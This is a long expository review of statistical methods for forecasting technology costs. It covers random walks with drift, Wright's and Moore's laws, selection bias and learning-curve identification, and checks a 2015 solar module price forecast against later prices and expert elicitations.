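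Farmer and Lafond could answer four of five questions about their own test, but not whether the model is well specified. They thought the version with a single θ was probably misspecified, because drift and volatility vary so much between technologies that they would have been surprised if θ did not. A misspecified model can still produce useful intervals if researchers have checked them against enough real errors, but relying on those intervals is riskier for a technology unlike the ones in the sample.

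A decade later, Baumgärtner and Farmer wrote that better testing on data not used in the fitting was still an important need, and that the best method of forecasting technology costs remained an open question.

### Longer windows

If a technology's drift never changes, a forecaster should use every price available. If the drift changes often, old prices reflect a trend that no longer exists, and a short window of recent prices may give better forecasts. The effect of window length on forecast accuracy is therefore indirect evidence about whether drifts are stable.

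Farmer and Lafond compared windows of 4, 8, 12 and 16 yearly changes. The errors fell as the window grew, by about as much as the model with constant parameters predicts. The pattern was much the same for windows of up to 35 changes, though only five technologies had enough data for the longest. They advise using the longest window possible.

Part of this improvement comes from how the errors are measured. Under the simple formula, moving from 4 changes to 16 cuts the normalized mean squared error at ten years from 105 to about 19. But these errors are in units of an estimated volatility, and that estimate also improves with more data. The expected squared error of the forecast itself falls from 35 to about 16 times the true variance K², which is still a large gain but much smaller than the gain in the normalized error.

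The set of technologies tested also changes with the length of the window. Only 20 of the 53 series have the 18 prices needed to test a window of 16 changes, and just eight of those 20 are chemicals or metals. The finding that old data help therefore rests on a minority of the technologies. It is also an average, so recent prices alone might have given better forecasts for a few of them.

Long-horizon forecasts give some evidence against constant drifts. Costs tended to end up slightly above the forecasts, so progress was somewhat slower than the earlier trend implied. This tendency was small enough to be chance up to 11 years ahead but probably not beyond that, although no more than 20 of the technologies have records long enough to test this. If drifts were constant, forecasts should have been too high about as often as too low, so progress in some of the long series may have slowed. Forecasts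 that extend a trend for 15 or 20 years may therefore be modestly too optimistic.

### Testing for a random walk

The formula depends on shocks that last. Economists usually check for this with a *unit-root test*, which in its basic form fits the equation

y(t) − y(t−1) = a + b·t + c·y(t−1) + noise

If c is zero, a cost that is unusually high this year has no tendency to return to its trend line, and the series has a *unit root*, as a random walk does. If c is −0.2, a fifth of the gap between the cost and its trend line closes each year.

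With fifteen prices, yearly noise easily hides a pull of one fifth, so the test usually fails to reject the random walk even when it is false. Statisticians say such a test has little *power*. The difference matters a great deal for a long forecast, because with a pull of one fifth only about 1% of a shock would remain after 20 years, whereas in a random walk all of it would.

For this reason Farmer and Lafond did not rely on the test. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* reports a related test, which checks whether cost keeps returning to a fixed relationship with cumulative production, and generally finds no sign that it does. This is weak evidence, because on series this short the test would often miss a real tendency to return. The paper does not treat the result as conclusive either.

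The pooled forecasts are more informative. Suppose costs fluctuated around a fixed line, with each year's deviation independent of the last, but a forecaster used the random walk. For a ten-year forecast from five changes, the same algebra gives an error variance of 7K², compared with 30K² if the random walk is true. The real errors were larger than even the random walk predicted, which is strong evidence against costs that return to a fixed line within a year.

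The evidence against a slow return is much weaker. If a fifth of each deviation disappears every year, the same calculation gives about 24K², which is hard to distinguish from 30K² in such noisy data. The case for the random walk is therefore mainly practical. Farmer and Lafond found that it forecast better than several alternatives and that its errors grew roughly as predicted.

### The technologies left out

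Farmer and Lafond wanted to study technologies that were improving, so they dropped the 13 whose average yearly change in cost was not significantly below zero at the 10% level. These included nuclear electricity, whose cost rose by about 14% a year in their data, as well as crude oil, petrol, cane sugar and American corn.

Both steady and fast improvement help a technology pass this test. Carbon black, a pigment used in tyres, passed with a drift of only −0.01 because its cost hardly fluctuated. Brazilian ethanol had a drift of about −0.05 but failed because its cost fluctuated too much for 25 years of data to establish a trend.

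The more serious problem is that the test used each technology's full record. A forecaster in the middle of a series could not have run it, because half of the evidence did not exist yet. Hindcasting is meant to exclude such later knowledge, but here it affected the choice of technologies.

The selection may make the measured errors too small, because it tends to remove technologies whose progress reversed. Suppose a technology's cost falls for ten years and then rises for ten. Its average change is near zero, so it fails the test and is excluded, although a forecast from year ten would have been badly wrong. If every technology's drift were constant, the selection would hardly matter. The forecast error depends on the difference between later and earlier changes, and the average over the whole record would contain almost no information about that difference.

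We do not know by how much, since Farmer and Lafond do not report errors for the 13. They did try dropping half of the technologies at random, but that does not answer the question because they drew only on the 53 that had passed. A stricter test would start with all 66, use only the prices known at each forecast date to decide which technologies appeared to be improving, and keep scoring those technologies even if their progress later stopped.

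Even the 66 were a favourable sample. The database consists mostly of cost curves that other researchers had published, and people seldom publish one for a product that did not get cheaper. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* acknowledges that the data probably have "a strong sample bias". So the error formula is best supported for technologies with a long record of falling costs, such as solar modules. A new technology with six promising prices could still turn out to resemble one of the 13.

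### Breaks inside the errors and outside them

The model has no term for structural breaks, but Farmer and Lafond say that their data contain several clear ones, and that the 6,391 forecasts include some made just before these breaks. They chose θ to match the measured errors, which include the misses from those forecasts, so the prediction intervals are wider than they would have been if no trend had ever changed. They think breaks are not large or common enough to make forecasting impossible.

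The resulting forecast intervals can be wide. For a technology with a drift of −0.10, a volatility of 0.15, 33 past changes and θ of 0.63, the central forecast for ten years ahead is 37% of today's cost, and the 95% interval runs from about 9% to 150%. Even if progress stopped on the day of the forecast and never resumed, the cost in ten years would probably still be inside the interval.

The argument works well for breaks of ordinary size and frequency, averaged over many technologies, but less well for any single technology. Suppose that nine technologies out of ten keep their drift and the tenth does not. An interval that is right on average will be too wide for the nine and too narrow for the tenth, and the formula cannot identify the tenth. An engineer who knows that the cheap raw material for a product is running out has information that past prices don't contain. Farmer and Lafond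 recommend using expert opinion alongside their method.

The pooled errors also leave out breaks that happened in the 13 excluded technologies or after a series ended. Many of the chemical series come from a book that the Boston Consulting Group published in 1972, so they end before the oil crisis of 1973 and 1974, when the price of crude oil roughly quadrupled. Oil and gas are the raw materials for ethylene, benzene, styrene and many of the other chemicals in the sample. A forecaster who extended those falling costs from 1972 would have met one of the largest shocks in the industry's history, but none of the 6,391 forecasts tests those series against it.

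## Time or production as the predictor of cost

The forecasts for the 53 technologies used only past prices and their dates. A forecaster who also knows that a government is about to pay for a large number of solar panels cannot include that information in a random walk with drift. The forecaster can include it by using Wright's law, which relates a product's cost to the number of units manufacturers have made so far.

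In 1936 Theodore Wright published a study of the cost of building aeroplanes. Early estimates of this kind suggested that cost fell by about 20% with each doubling of cumulative production. The general form of the law is

p = p(1) · Z^(−b)

Here Z is cumulative production, p(1) is the cost of the first unit, and b measures how strongly cost responds to production. Each doubling of Z multiplies the cost by 2^(−b). If b is 1/3, the cost falls by 21% between the hundredth unit and the two-hundredth, and by the same percentage between the millionth and the two-millionth. The usual explanation is *learning by doing*: workers and managers find better ways to make a product as they make it.

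*Arrow's 'Learning by Doing' and Complexity Economics* quotes the economist Kenneth Arrow, who began his 1962 paper on learning by calling trend projections "basically a confession of ignorance". His practical objection was that they are not policy variables. A government cannot change the date, but it can buy more solar panels in 2030. If production lowers cost, a forecaster can estimate how that purchase would affect the price. The purchase would have no effect if cost depended only on the date, and a buyer who wanted cheaper panels would do better to wait.

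### Sahal's identity

In 1979 Devendra Sahal pointed out that the two laws can be impossible to tell apart. Suppose that the logarithm of cumulative production grows by g every year:

Z(t) = Z(0) · exp(g·t)

Putting this into Wright's law gives

p(t) = p(0) · [Z(t)/Z(0)]^(−b) = p(0) · exp(−b·g·t)

This is Moore's law with a drift of −b·g. If g is 0.30 and b is 1/3, the drift is −0.10, so the cost falls by about 10% a year. Under both laws, the cost after ten years is then 37% of its present level.

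The two laws give different forecasts only when the growth rate g changes. If g halves to 0.15, Wright's law gives a drift of −0.05 and a cost after ten years of 61% of its starting value. Moore's law still gives 37%, so the forecasts differ by a factor of 1.65.

In practice the two forecasts diverge more slowly, because cumulative production includes everything made before the slowdown. If the growth rate of *yearly* production drops from 0.30 to 0.15, cumulative production still grows eightfold in ten years, compared with 4.5-fold if the growth rate of cumulative production had halved at once. Under Wright's law, the cost then falls to 50% of its present level, and the two forecasts differ by a factor of only 1.36.

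Either gap is small compared with the ten-year forecast interval that Farmer and Lafond's formula gave for a technology much like solar modules, which ran from 9% to 150% of today's cost. A single technology whose production slowed down would therefore provide little evidence about which law was right.

### Tests on many technologies

Nagy and colleagues compared the laws by hindcasting the costs of 62 technologies. Besides Wright's and Moore's laws, they tested a version of Wright's law with a one-year lag and a law proposed by Goddard, in which cost depends on yearly production through economies of scale. A fifth law combined yearly and cumulative production. They dropped only the sixth, Nordhaus's mixture of time and production, for overfitting.

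Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. The errors of Moore's law grew faster with the forecast horizon, but the difference was only borderline significant at the 5% level. Goddard's law did worse at short horizons, which suggests that cumulative production contains some information that yearly production lacks. Errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between laws.

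Bailey, Bui and colleagues (2012), in *Forecasting technological innovation*, also hindcast 62 technologies and found that production forecast cost better than time did. The result held for randomly chosen subsets. They attributed part of the advantage to the link between production and revenue. An industry's revenue is price times quantity, so it can grow only if price falls more slowly than production rises. With steady growth, this requires b to be below 1. The two studies share two authors, Farmer and Bui, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent studies would be.

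*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* turned Wright's law into a time-series model with prediction intervals. If x is the logarithm of cumulative production, the model is

y(t) − y(t−1) = −b·[x(t) − x(t−1)] + shock

As in the random walk with drift, shocks accumulate. If they are independent with volatility σ, the error of a forecast τ years ahead has

variance = σ²·(τ + G²/S)

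G is the total growth of x over the forecast period, and S is the sum of the squares of its past yearly growth. The first term comes from future shocks and the second from the error in the estimate of b. When x grows by the same amount every year, G²/S equals τ²/m, and the formula becomes the one for Moore's law. If future growth is half as fast as past growth, the second term is a quarter as large, because the forecaster applies the mistaken b to less new production. Irregular past growth also reduces this term, because it makes S larger and b easier to estimate.

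Lafond and his co-authors tested this model on 51 technologies, with horizons of up to 20 years. When a forecast from Moore's law was too high, the forecast from Wright's law was usually too high by a similar amount. Wright's law was slightly more accurate at the longest horizons, but the researchers put little weight on the difference because few of the forecasts reached that far.

This is a modest result for Wright's law, because its forecasts used the cumulative production that each technology actually reached, which no real forecaster would have known. Alberth found a much larger advantage for Wright's law in 2008, but measured the forecast horizon in doublings of cumulative production instead of years, so the results are hard to compare.

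### Why the forecasts agree

Knowing future production helped so little because production mostly grew steadily. Cumulative production is even smoother, since one bad year hardly changes a total built up over decades. The paper derives an approximate rule for this smoothing when yearly output follows a random walk with drift. If output grows by 0.10 a year, the yearly growth of cumulative production is only 22% as volatile as that of output. If it grows by 0.30 a year, the figure is 39%.

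Five of the 51 technologies show how well Sahal's identity holds:

| Technology | Growth of cumulative production, g | Volatility of that growth | b | −b·g | Measured drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 0.58 | 0.12 | 0.85 | −0.49 | −0.50 |
| Solar modules | 0.32 | 0.13 | 0.38 | −0.12 | −0.12 |
| Primary aluminium | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.21 | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| Laser diodes | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.27 | −0.22 | −0.29 |
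| Wind turbines | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.07 | −0.03 | −0.04 |

The agreement in the top three rows follows almost entirely from arithmetic. If g hardly varies, the estimate of b will be close to the drift divided by g. Sahal's identity therefore holds for these products because their production grew steadily, and it would hold even if production had no effect on cost.

Cumulative production is also partly a guess, because records seldom begin with the first unit. Lafond and his co-authors assumed that output grew at the same average rate before the record began as it did afterward. Earlier production then equals the first recorded year's output divided by the growth rate. American milk output grew by only 0.8% a year, so its estimated earlier production is about 125 times the first recorded year's output. Cumulative production then takes a century to double, and b comes out at 2.6, which would imply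 that each doubling cut the cost by 83%. This estimate results from the assumption and the slow growth, so it doesn't measure how much farmers learn from practice.

Some evidence counts against production as a predictor of cost. The paper cites Funk and Magee, who found that technologies improved significantly before much had been produced. Magee and colleagues found that costs kept falling exponentially in fields where experience did not grow exponentially, although they measured experience by yearly patents.

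### Nordhaus's objection

Suppose that both time and production affect cost. In a year when the logarithm of cumulative production grows by g, the logarithm of cost falls by a + b·g, where a is the progress that would have happened anyway and b measures the effect of production. If g is always 0.30 and the logarithm of cost always falls by 0.10, then a = 0 with b = 1/3 fits the data perfectly, but so do a = 0.10 with b = 0 and a = 0.05 with b = 1/6. Another twenty years of the same growth would not distinguish between them.

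In real data, the growth of production often varies too little to separate its effect from that of a time trend. The record for styrene covers 15 years, and the growth of its cumulative production had a volatility of only 0.008. By a rough calculation from the published figures, adding a time trend to the equation would give b a standard error of about 1.7, compared with an estimate of 0.6 without the trend. Solar modules have 41 years of data and less regular growth, which reduces the standard error to about 0.17, still nearly half the estimate of 0.38.

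Falling costs can also increase production, because people buy more of a product when it gets cheaper. Clancy, in the newsletter *What's New Under the Sun*, explains that steady progress unrelated to production can therefore generate a perfect learning curve. If the logarithm of a product's cost falls by 0.10 a year thanks to research elsewhere, and buyers purchase about 3% more for every 1% fall in price, the logarithm of production rises by 0.30 a year, and a plot of cost against cumulative production gives b = 1/3. In this example, a subsidy would increase sales without making the product any cheaper to produce.

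Nordhaus (2014), in *The Perils of the Learning Model for Modeling Endogenous Technological Change*, combined these problems in one model. Cost falls through both learning and outside progress. Demand grows at a rate d of its own, as population and incomes rise, and also responds to price with an *elasticity* ε, the percentage rise in sales for each 1% fall in price. If growth is steady, someone who relates cost to cumulative production alone will estimate

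apparent b = (a + b·d) / (a·ε + d)

The apparent learning coefficient exceeds the true one by a·(1 − b·ε)/(a·ε + d). This difference is positive whenever there is outside progress (a > 0) and b·ε is below 1, which the model requires for steady growth. Nordhaus concluded that estimates of learning will generally be too high.

For example, if a is 0.05, b is 1/6, ε is 1 and d is 0.20, production grows by 0.30 a year and the cost falls by 0.10 a year. The apparent b is then 1/3, twice the true value. A government that relied on the apparent b would expect doubling cumulative production to reduce the cost by 21%, but the reduction would be only 11%.

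The bias doesn't affect a forecast that assumes production will keep growing at the same rate, because the errors in a and b cancel, but it does matter when growth changes. If g halves, the true cost in this example falls to 47% of its present level after ten years, compared with forecasts of 61% from Wright's law with b = 1/3 and 37% from Moore's law.

### Production driven by a war

To separate learning from outside progress, researchers need production that changes unevenly and for reasons unrelated to cost. *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020) uses American military production during the Second World War for this purpose. Defence spending rose almost thirtyfold between 1940 and 1942. The armed forces ordered what they needed at the front, with little regard for price. A War Department review board wrote in 1943 that "the criterion is not low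 costs but victory". Production climbed quickly, levelled off and then fell, so it was far from exponential.

In one of their examples, Ford began making the M-20 armoured car in May 1943 and reached 400 a month by September, but output had dropped sharply by the following spring. Labour hours per car still fell more or less continuously. This is evidence against Goddard's law, under which lower output should have raised the cost. It does not distinguish Wright's law from Moore's, because cumulative production kept rising as time passed.

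Lafond and colleagues pooled data on many products. They assembled 152 monthly series of labour hours per unit, mostly for aircraft, and collected an early and a late unit cost for 523 military products, partly from a formerly classified handbook in the US National Archives. They also used price indices for contracts in ten overlapping branches of the War Department and included seven of them in the pooled estimate. In each data set they estimated the effect of cumulative production with and without a time trend.

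| Data | Cost reduction per doubling, no time trend | Cost reduction per doubling, with time trend | Share of the decline due to the time trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour hours | 16% | 14% | 33% |
| Unit costs | 7% | 4% | 60% |
| Contract prices | 12% | 7% | 54% |

Learning looks weaker in all three data sets once the time trend is included, as Nordhaus's argument implies, but it does not disappear. The journal version, *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), again finds that learning and the time trend contribute in roughly similar proportions.

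The labour data support this conclusion best. In the contract data, neither time nor production has a statistically significant effect when the equation contains only those two, and the effect of production disappears if each branch has its own time trend. The split between time and production also depends on how much the factories are assumed to have made before the war. For aircraft, Lafond and colleagues assumed that earlier production was a fifth of the wartime total. Under other plausible assumptions, time's share was often larger, up to about 70%.

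Demand also depended partly on cost. When two aircraft could do the same job, the armed forces may have favoured the cheaper one, and an efficient supplier could hope for more orders.

The time trend in the labour data is also about 2.2% a month, or 23% a year, and ordinary technical progress is seldom that fast. Some of the trend may reflect new machinery, which reduces the labour needed for each unit. Thompson had already found that better equipment explained most of the productivity gains in building Liberty ships, the standard American wartime cargo vessels. Mishina's study of the Boeing plant that built the B-17 bomber rejected cumulative production as a source of savings, because productivity stopped growing when output was cut back. Lafond and colleagues did not find that pattern across their wider data.

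Applying the wartime shares to a modern technology is risky because wartime factories mostly made large numbers of a fixed design, whereas many of the products that governments now subsidise are redesigned repeatedly. The basic design of the B-17, for example, hardly changed after the first 134 of 6,981 aircraft.

### Other replies, and the forecaster's choice

Psychologists have more direct evidence that practice helps. In experiments, people get faster at tasks such as reading inverted text when they repeat them, and falling costs cannot be the reason for the repetition. These experiments establish that individuals learn, but not how much of an industry's cost decline comes from learning.

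Some economists have tried to isolate the effect of production statistically, using *instrumental variables*, which are outside influences that change production without affecting cost directly. *Bending the learning curve* (Witajewski-Baltvilks, Verdolini and Tavoni, 2015) instead works out conditions under which cumulative production can stand in for deeper causes, such as research, and still give estimates that climate-policy models can use. If those conditions hold, a modeller does not need to know whether the savings came from manufacturing or research.

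For a forecast that assumes business as usual, Moore's law is simpler than Wright's law and almost as accurate. Wright's law becomes useful when production is about to depart from its trend, but the forecaster then needs to predict production too. Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues (2026), in *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion*, give a 90% interval of 18 to 290 petawatt-hours a year for the world's solar output in 2050, a sixteenfold range. If cumulative production were equally uncertain and the exponent b in Wright's law were known to be exactly 1/3, the cost forecast would span a factor of 2.5 even without shocks to the cost itself.

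## Solar panels and other energy technologies: forecasts against later costs

Hindcasts test a method on prices that already existed when its designers chose it. A published forecast is a harder test, because nobody can adjust the method afterwards to suit the outcome. In 2015, Farmer and Lafond published a forecast of solar module prices (the price of the panels alone, without a power plant's mounting, wiring and labour). They used prices up to 2013 to forecast the price in every year to 2030, and more than ten years of later prices are now available to check the forecast against.

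### The forecast made from 2013 prices

The last price in the series was $0.82 per watt. The 33 yearly changes before it gave a drift of −0.10 and a volatility of 0.15, and the pooled errors of the 53 technologies supplied the value of 0.63 for θ, the share of each shock that carries over into the next year. The year 2024 is 11 years ahead, so the median forecast in 2013 dollars is

0.82 · exp(−0.10 · 11) = $0.27 per watt

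Carried-over shocks make the variance of the error larger than K²·(τ + τ²/m). The full expression is

variance = K²/(1 + θ²) · [(1 + θ² + 2θ·(m − 1)/m) · (τ + τ²/m) − 2θ]

With 33 past changes and a horizon of 11 years, τ + τ²/m is 14.7, the term in square brackets is 37.1 and the variance is 0.60, so the standard deviation of the logarithm is 0.77. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard deviations, or 1.52, on each side of the median. Since exp(1.52) is about 4.6, the interval for 2024 runs from $0.06 to $1.24.

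For 2030, the same calculation gives a median of $0.15 and an interval from $0.02 to $1.13. Farmer and Lafond estimated about a 5% chance that modules would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013.

Much of this width comes from a single episode in the early 2000s, when module prices moved far from their trend and raised the estimated volatility. With a volatility of 0.10 instead of 0.15, the interval for 2024 would have run only from $0.10 to $0.75.

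Farmer and Lafond also used the method to compare solar with a hypothetical power source that cost a third as much in 2013 and whose price had no upward or downward trend. At a drift of −0.10, solar's median forecast price takes 11 years to fall to a third of its starting level, so solar has a 50% chance of being cheaper in 2024. If the rival's price stayed constant, that chance would reach about 72% by 2030. Random shocks to the rival's price don't change the date when the chance is 50%, but they move the probabilities for other years closer to 50%.

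### What modules cost in 2024 and 2025

Checking the forecast requires choosing a price series. Farmer and Lafond's module prices came from the public releases of three market research firms. Our World in Data's *Solar photovoltaic module price* (2025) joins those prices to older and newer ones, and from 2010 onward uses benchmark prices for modules sold in Europe. *Renewable power generation costs in 2025* (Dardour, Ayres and Zamora, 2026), a report for the International Renewable Energy Agency, gives the European prices by module type. Industry figures that Human Progress reproduces are far lower, at about $0.08 a watt at the end of 2024 and $0.09 at the end of 2025.

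Overall US prices rose by about 33% from 2013 to 2024 and by about 36% from 2013 to 2025. Dividing 2024 module prices by 1.33 and 2025 module prices by 1.36 converts them to 2013 dollars. Bifacial modules, which collect light on both sides, lead the market.

| Module price | As reported | In 2013 dollars | Median forecast | Standard deviations from the median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bifacial, Europe, 2024 | $0.28 | $0.21 | $0.27 | −0.4 |
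| High-efficiency, Europe, 2024 | $0.20 | $0.15 | $0.27 | −0.8 |
| Industry figure, end of 2024 | $0.08 | $0.06 | $0.27 | −2.0 |
| Bifacial, Europe, 2025 | $0.27 | $0.20 | $0.25 | −0.3 |
| High-efficiency, Europe, 2025 | $0.15 | $0.11 | $0.25 | −1.0 |
| Industry figure, end of 2025 | $0.09 | $0.07 | $0.25 | −1.6 |

All six prices are below the median forecast but inside the 95% interval. The European bifacial price is a little below the median, while the industry figure for 2024 is almost exactly on the interval's lower edge. High-efficiency modules in Europe had already fallen below the median forecast for 2030.

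Some of the fall came from pricing rather than technical progress. Dardour and colleagues report that overcapacity and weak demand abroad pushed Chinese manufacturers to sell modules near or even below production cost. Manufacturers cannot sell below cost indefinitely, so part of the gap between the forecast and the industry figures may close again.

The model also fits the path to these prices less well than it fits the end point. Panel prices halved in 2023, according to pv magazine's *ITRPV says solar module prices fell 50% in 2023* (2024). Halving lowers the logarithm of the price by 0.69, when the expected fall was 0.10. The difference of 0.59 is about four times the volatility of 0.15. If yearly shocks were normally distributed with that standard deviation, a fall this large would happen about once in 25,000 years. Using yearly average prices would make the fall smaller, but it would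 probably still be unusual.

Raw material prices explain part of the drop in module prices. Polysilicon, the refined silicon in most solar cells, cost an average of $11 a kilogram in 2020, $39 in 2022 and $5 in 2024, according to Dardour and colleagues' data. To that extent, module prices fell because a shortage ended, and the shock faded as shocks do in a trend-stationary model.

### How much one technology can prove

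One price inside a 95% interval is weak evidence that the interval is right. Even if such intervals contained only 80% of outcomes, the solar price would have had an 80% chance of falling inside. The 2024 interval is also so wide, spanning a factor of 21, that an unchanged price of $0.82 would have fallen inside it, 1.4 standard deviations above the median. The 2025 prices add little evidence because they reflect nearly all the shocks that shaped the 2024 prices. Testing whether 95% intervals contain the outcome 95% of the time would require forecasts for many technologies with separate histories.

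The central forecast for 2024 was about a third above the price of European bifacial modules, whereas the obvious alternative, a forecast of no change, would have been four times that price. But solar was already a well-known success in 2013, so this result is weak evidence of how accurate such forecasts would be for technologies with a less steady record.

In an earlier forecast from data that ended in 2009, Nagy and colleagues expected electricity from household solar panels to cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a typical error range of 3 to 12 cents, and 2 cents in 2030. Dardour and colleagues give a world average of 6.1 cents for large solar plants in 2020, or about 4 cents in 2009 dollars. Electricity from household systems costs more than electricity from large plants, so the comparison is rough, but it does not suggest a large error.

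Industry experts at the time correctly expected the cost increase of the late 2000s to be brief. The average cost of electricity from new large plants halved between 2010 and 2013. In this case, Nagy and colleagues' fixed line was a better guide than the latest price, although the random walk has the better average record across technologies.

### Experts and models on the same technologies

Energy planners more often rely on *expert elicitation*, in which specialists estimate future costs, usually as ranges with probabilities attached. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng et al., 2021) was the first paper to systematically compare such ranges with forecasts from statistical models.

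They gathered 25 sets of expert estimates from surveys conducted between 2007 and 2016, along with records of actual costs. They had both for six energy technologies. They then used four models, all versions of Moore's law or Wright's law, to generate forecasts as if from various past years. Finally, they compared all the forecasts with actual costs in 2019, and the longest horizon was ten years.

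The models' ranges, from the 5th to the 95th percentile, contained the 2019 cost much more often than the experts' ranges did. The models' medians were also closer to the actual cost for five of the six technologies, according to CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, an announcement from a research institute that took part.

Coverage alone would not prove much, because a wide enough range contains almost any outcome. When Meng and colleagues forecast the costs of ten technologies in 2030, the experts' ranges were generally narrower than the models'. Some of the models' advantage in coverage therefore probably comes from their wider ranges. The accuracy of the medians is separate evidence, because widening a range does not make its median more accurate.

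Six technologies is a very small sample. If experts and models were equally good, and the results for the six technologies were independent, one side would win on at least five of them 22% of the time. The results were probably not independent, because the technologies belong to one industry and went through the same decade. The researchers warned against concluding that models beat experts in most cases.

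For five of the six technologies, the median forecasts from both experts and models were higher than the actual cost in 2019. Meng and colleagues attribute this to structural change across the energy sector, driven by widespread policies and by social and market forces. If they are right, a model fitted to earlier prices could not have predicted the faster decline, because the data did not yet reflect the policies that caused it.

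This error is in the opposite direction from the one in the pooled study of 53 technologies, where progress at long horizons was slightly slower than forecast. The two findings are compatible, since most of those technologies were chemicals and metals, and many of their records ended in 1972. A forecaster who corrected for either bias would need a reason to think that the future will resemble one of these samples more than the other.

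### Later evidence on expert forecasts

*Expert elicitation survey on future wind energy costs* (Wiser, Jenni and colleagues, 2016) reported the forecasts of 163 leading specialists. Wind energy costs then fell far more in five years than they had predicted. *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs* reported a new survey from 2020, in which experts expected costs to fall by a further 37% to 49% by 2050. Their forecasts were about 50% below those of 2015. Much of the revision came from starting at the new, lower cost, just as a random-walk forecast starts from the latest value after an unexpected change.

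Experts on batteries for electric trucks made a larger error. *Using learning curves to guide the energy transition* cites a database of 1,100 expert forecasts in which the price of a battery pack falls to around $100 per kilowatt-hour in 2050. The market reached that price in 2024. The paper recommends extrapolating from past production instead. Assuming that costs fall 28% with each doubling of production, it projects a price of $27 per kilowatt-hour in 2050.

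That alternative depends heavily on future production. At the paper's learning rate, a fall from $100 to $27 takes about four doublings. Production had been growing by 60% a year, which would produce four doublings in six years. The 2050 figure is therefore plausible only if growth slows sharply, and the date of the slowdown affects the forecast far more than the small errors in the fit to past prices.

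Experts may be more useful when forecasters ask them to rate a technology's characteristics rather than estimate its costs. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method that Sievert and colleagues published in 2024, in which experts rate how complex a technology's design is and how much each installation has to differ from the last. The researchers then look up how quickly costs have fallen for technologies with similar ratings. For solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, which uses mirrors to collect heat, the projected ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83% to 100%.

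Overlap is a lenient measure if the ranges are wide, and three technologies are an even smaller sample than six. But the method addresses a weakness of time-series models, which can't produce forecasts until a technology has a price history. It also draws on knowledge that experts are more likely to have. For example, an engineer can see that a geothermal plant needs a new design for each site without knowing what the plant will cost in 2040.

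### Energy costs that did not fall

Any method that extends a decline would appear accurate for solar modules, because their cost kept falling. Nuclear power, coal and coal-fired power plants are better tests of whether a forecaster could have recognised that a technology's cost would not keep falling.

The first commercial nuclear power station opened in 1956, two years before solar cells were first put to practical use, on a satellite. A time-series forecaster in 1956 had no cost record to extend. Expert judgment was not a good substitute, because experts' cost forecasts for American plants stayed too low for decades.

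Once cost data existed, they showed an upward trend. Farmer and Lafond estimate a drift of +0.13 and a volatility of 0.22 from 20 years of American data. For ten years ahead, their formula would give a median forecast of 3.7 times the current cost, with a 95% interval from about a third of that cost to 40 times it. This range is too wide to plan with, but the upward trend would have helped correct the experts.

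Even the drift is suspect. A drift of 0.13 over 19 yearly changes means that the last cost was almost 12 times the first, yet Farmer and Lafond say nuclear costs generally rose by a factor of two or three. The drift depends only on the first and last values, so an unusually cheap first year and an expensive last one can greatly exaggerate the trend. This matters especially for reactors, because they come into operation a few at a time and differ from one another.

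Coal had a much longer price record. Its inflation-adjusted price in the United States fluctuated by a factor of about three over 150 years, with no long-run trend, and around 2015 it was about the same as in 1890. A forecaster with the whole record would have predicted no change, but one who had only a decade or two of rising prices would have predicted further increases.

The drift formula shows how much that mistake increases forecast error. If the true drift is zero, a forecaster who estimates it from 20 yearly changes has an error variance of 40K² at a horizon of 20 years, compared with 20K² for one who assumes zero drift. Assuming zero drift is therefore better for a fuel that has shown no sign of progress over a century.

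Coal prices may also have varied too little for a random walk. With yearly shocks of about 6%, a random walk without drift would typically cover a range of about a factor of three in 150 years. If coal's yearly shocks were much larger than that, the narrow range of its prices would suggest that high prices tend to fall back and low ones to recover. Statistical tests nonetheless fail to reject a random walk.

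Coal-fired power plants are the hardest of the three cases. Their construction costs fell until around 1980 and then rose, so after that the advice to use the longest available record would have made forecasts worse. Suppose, as an invented example, that costs fall by 2% a year for forty years and then rise by 2% a year. Ten years after the turn, the average over the whole record is still a fall of about 1.2% a year. A forecast for the next decade based on that average would be about 27% too low, while a forecast based on the last ten years alone would be right.

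A forecaster in 1982, with only two years of rising costs, could not have known which record to use. Some of the later rise may also come from a change in the product. Farmer and Lafond note that making electricity cleaner and safer costs money, and that this has affected the prices of both coal and nuclear power. A plant that pollutes less is a different product from its predecessor, so adjusting the data for quality would remove part of the increase.

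Fuel costs limit how far the cost of coal-fired electricity can fall, and this limit does not appear in the plant's cost history. Around 2015, fuel made up about 40% of the cost. Even if everything else became free, the total could fall by only 60% unless coal got cheaper or plants burned it more efficiently. Typical plants turned about a third of the coal's energy into electricity, so doubling their efficiency would have been a very large improvement, but it would only have halved the fuel cost.

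Some renewable energy has also become more expensive. Dardour and colleagues find that between 2010 and 2025 the cost of electricity from new plants fell by 89% for solar and 71% for onshore wind, but rose by 41% for hydropower and 53% for geothermal. Factories make millions of identical solar panels, whereas dams and geothermal wells have to suit their sites. Meng and colleagues find a related pattern in their forecasts for 2030, where the models gave lower costs than the experts for the more modular technologies and higher costs for the less modular ones.

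### From module prices to the cost of the energy transition

In *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, Way and colleagues (2022) applied probabilistic cost forecasts to the whole energy system. They argued that traditional energy models had repeatedly underestimated how fast renewables would spread and overestimated their costs. Their forecasts covered solar panels, wind power, batteries and electrolysers, which use electricity to make hydrogen.

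Way and colleagues compared three scenarios: a fast transition to clean energy, a slow one, and none. Each scenario sets how much of each technology the world builds every year. They used Wright's law with random shocks to forecast a range of possible costs from cumulative production. For each random draw, they multiplied each year's cost by the amount of energy and added up the years, and many draws gave a distribution of total costs. They found that the fast transition would probably save trillions of dollars compared with continuing to use fossil fuels, even without counting the benefits to the climate.

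The result depends on technology costs falling while fossil fuel prices show no long-run decline, and on production causing the cost reductions. Suppose a technology gets 20% cheaper with each doubling of cumulative production, and that production grows eightfold in a fast scenario but only doubles in a slow one. The technology then costs 36% less in the fast scenario than in the slow one. If half of the apparent learning would have happened over time regardless of production, it costs only 20% less.

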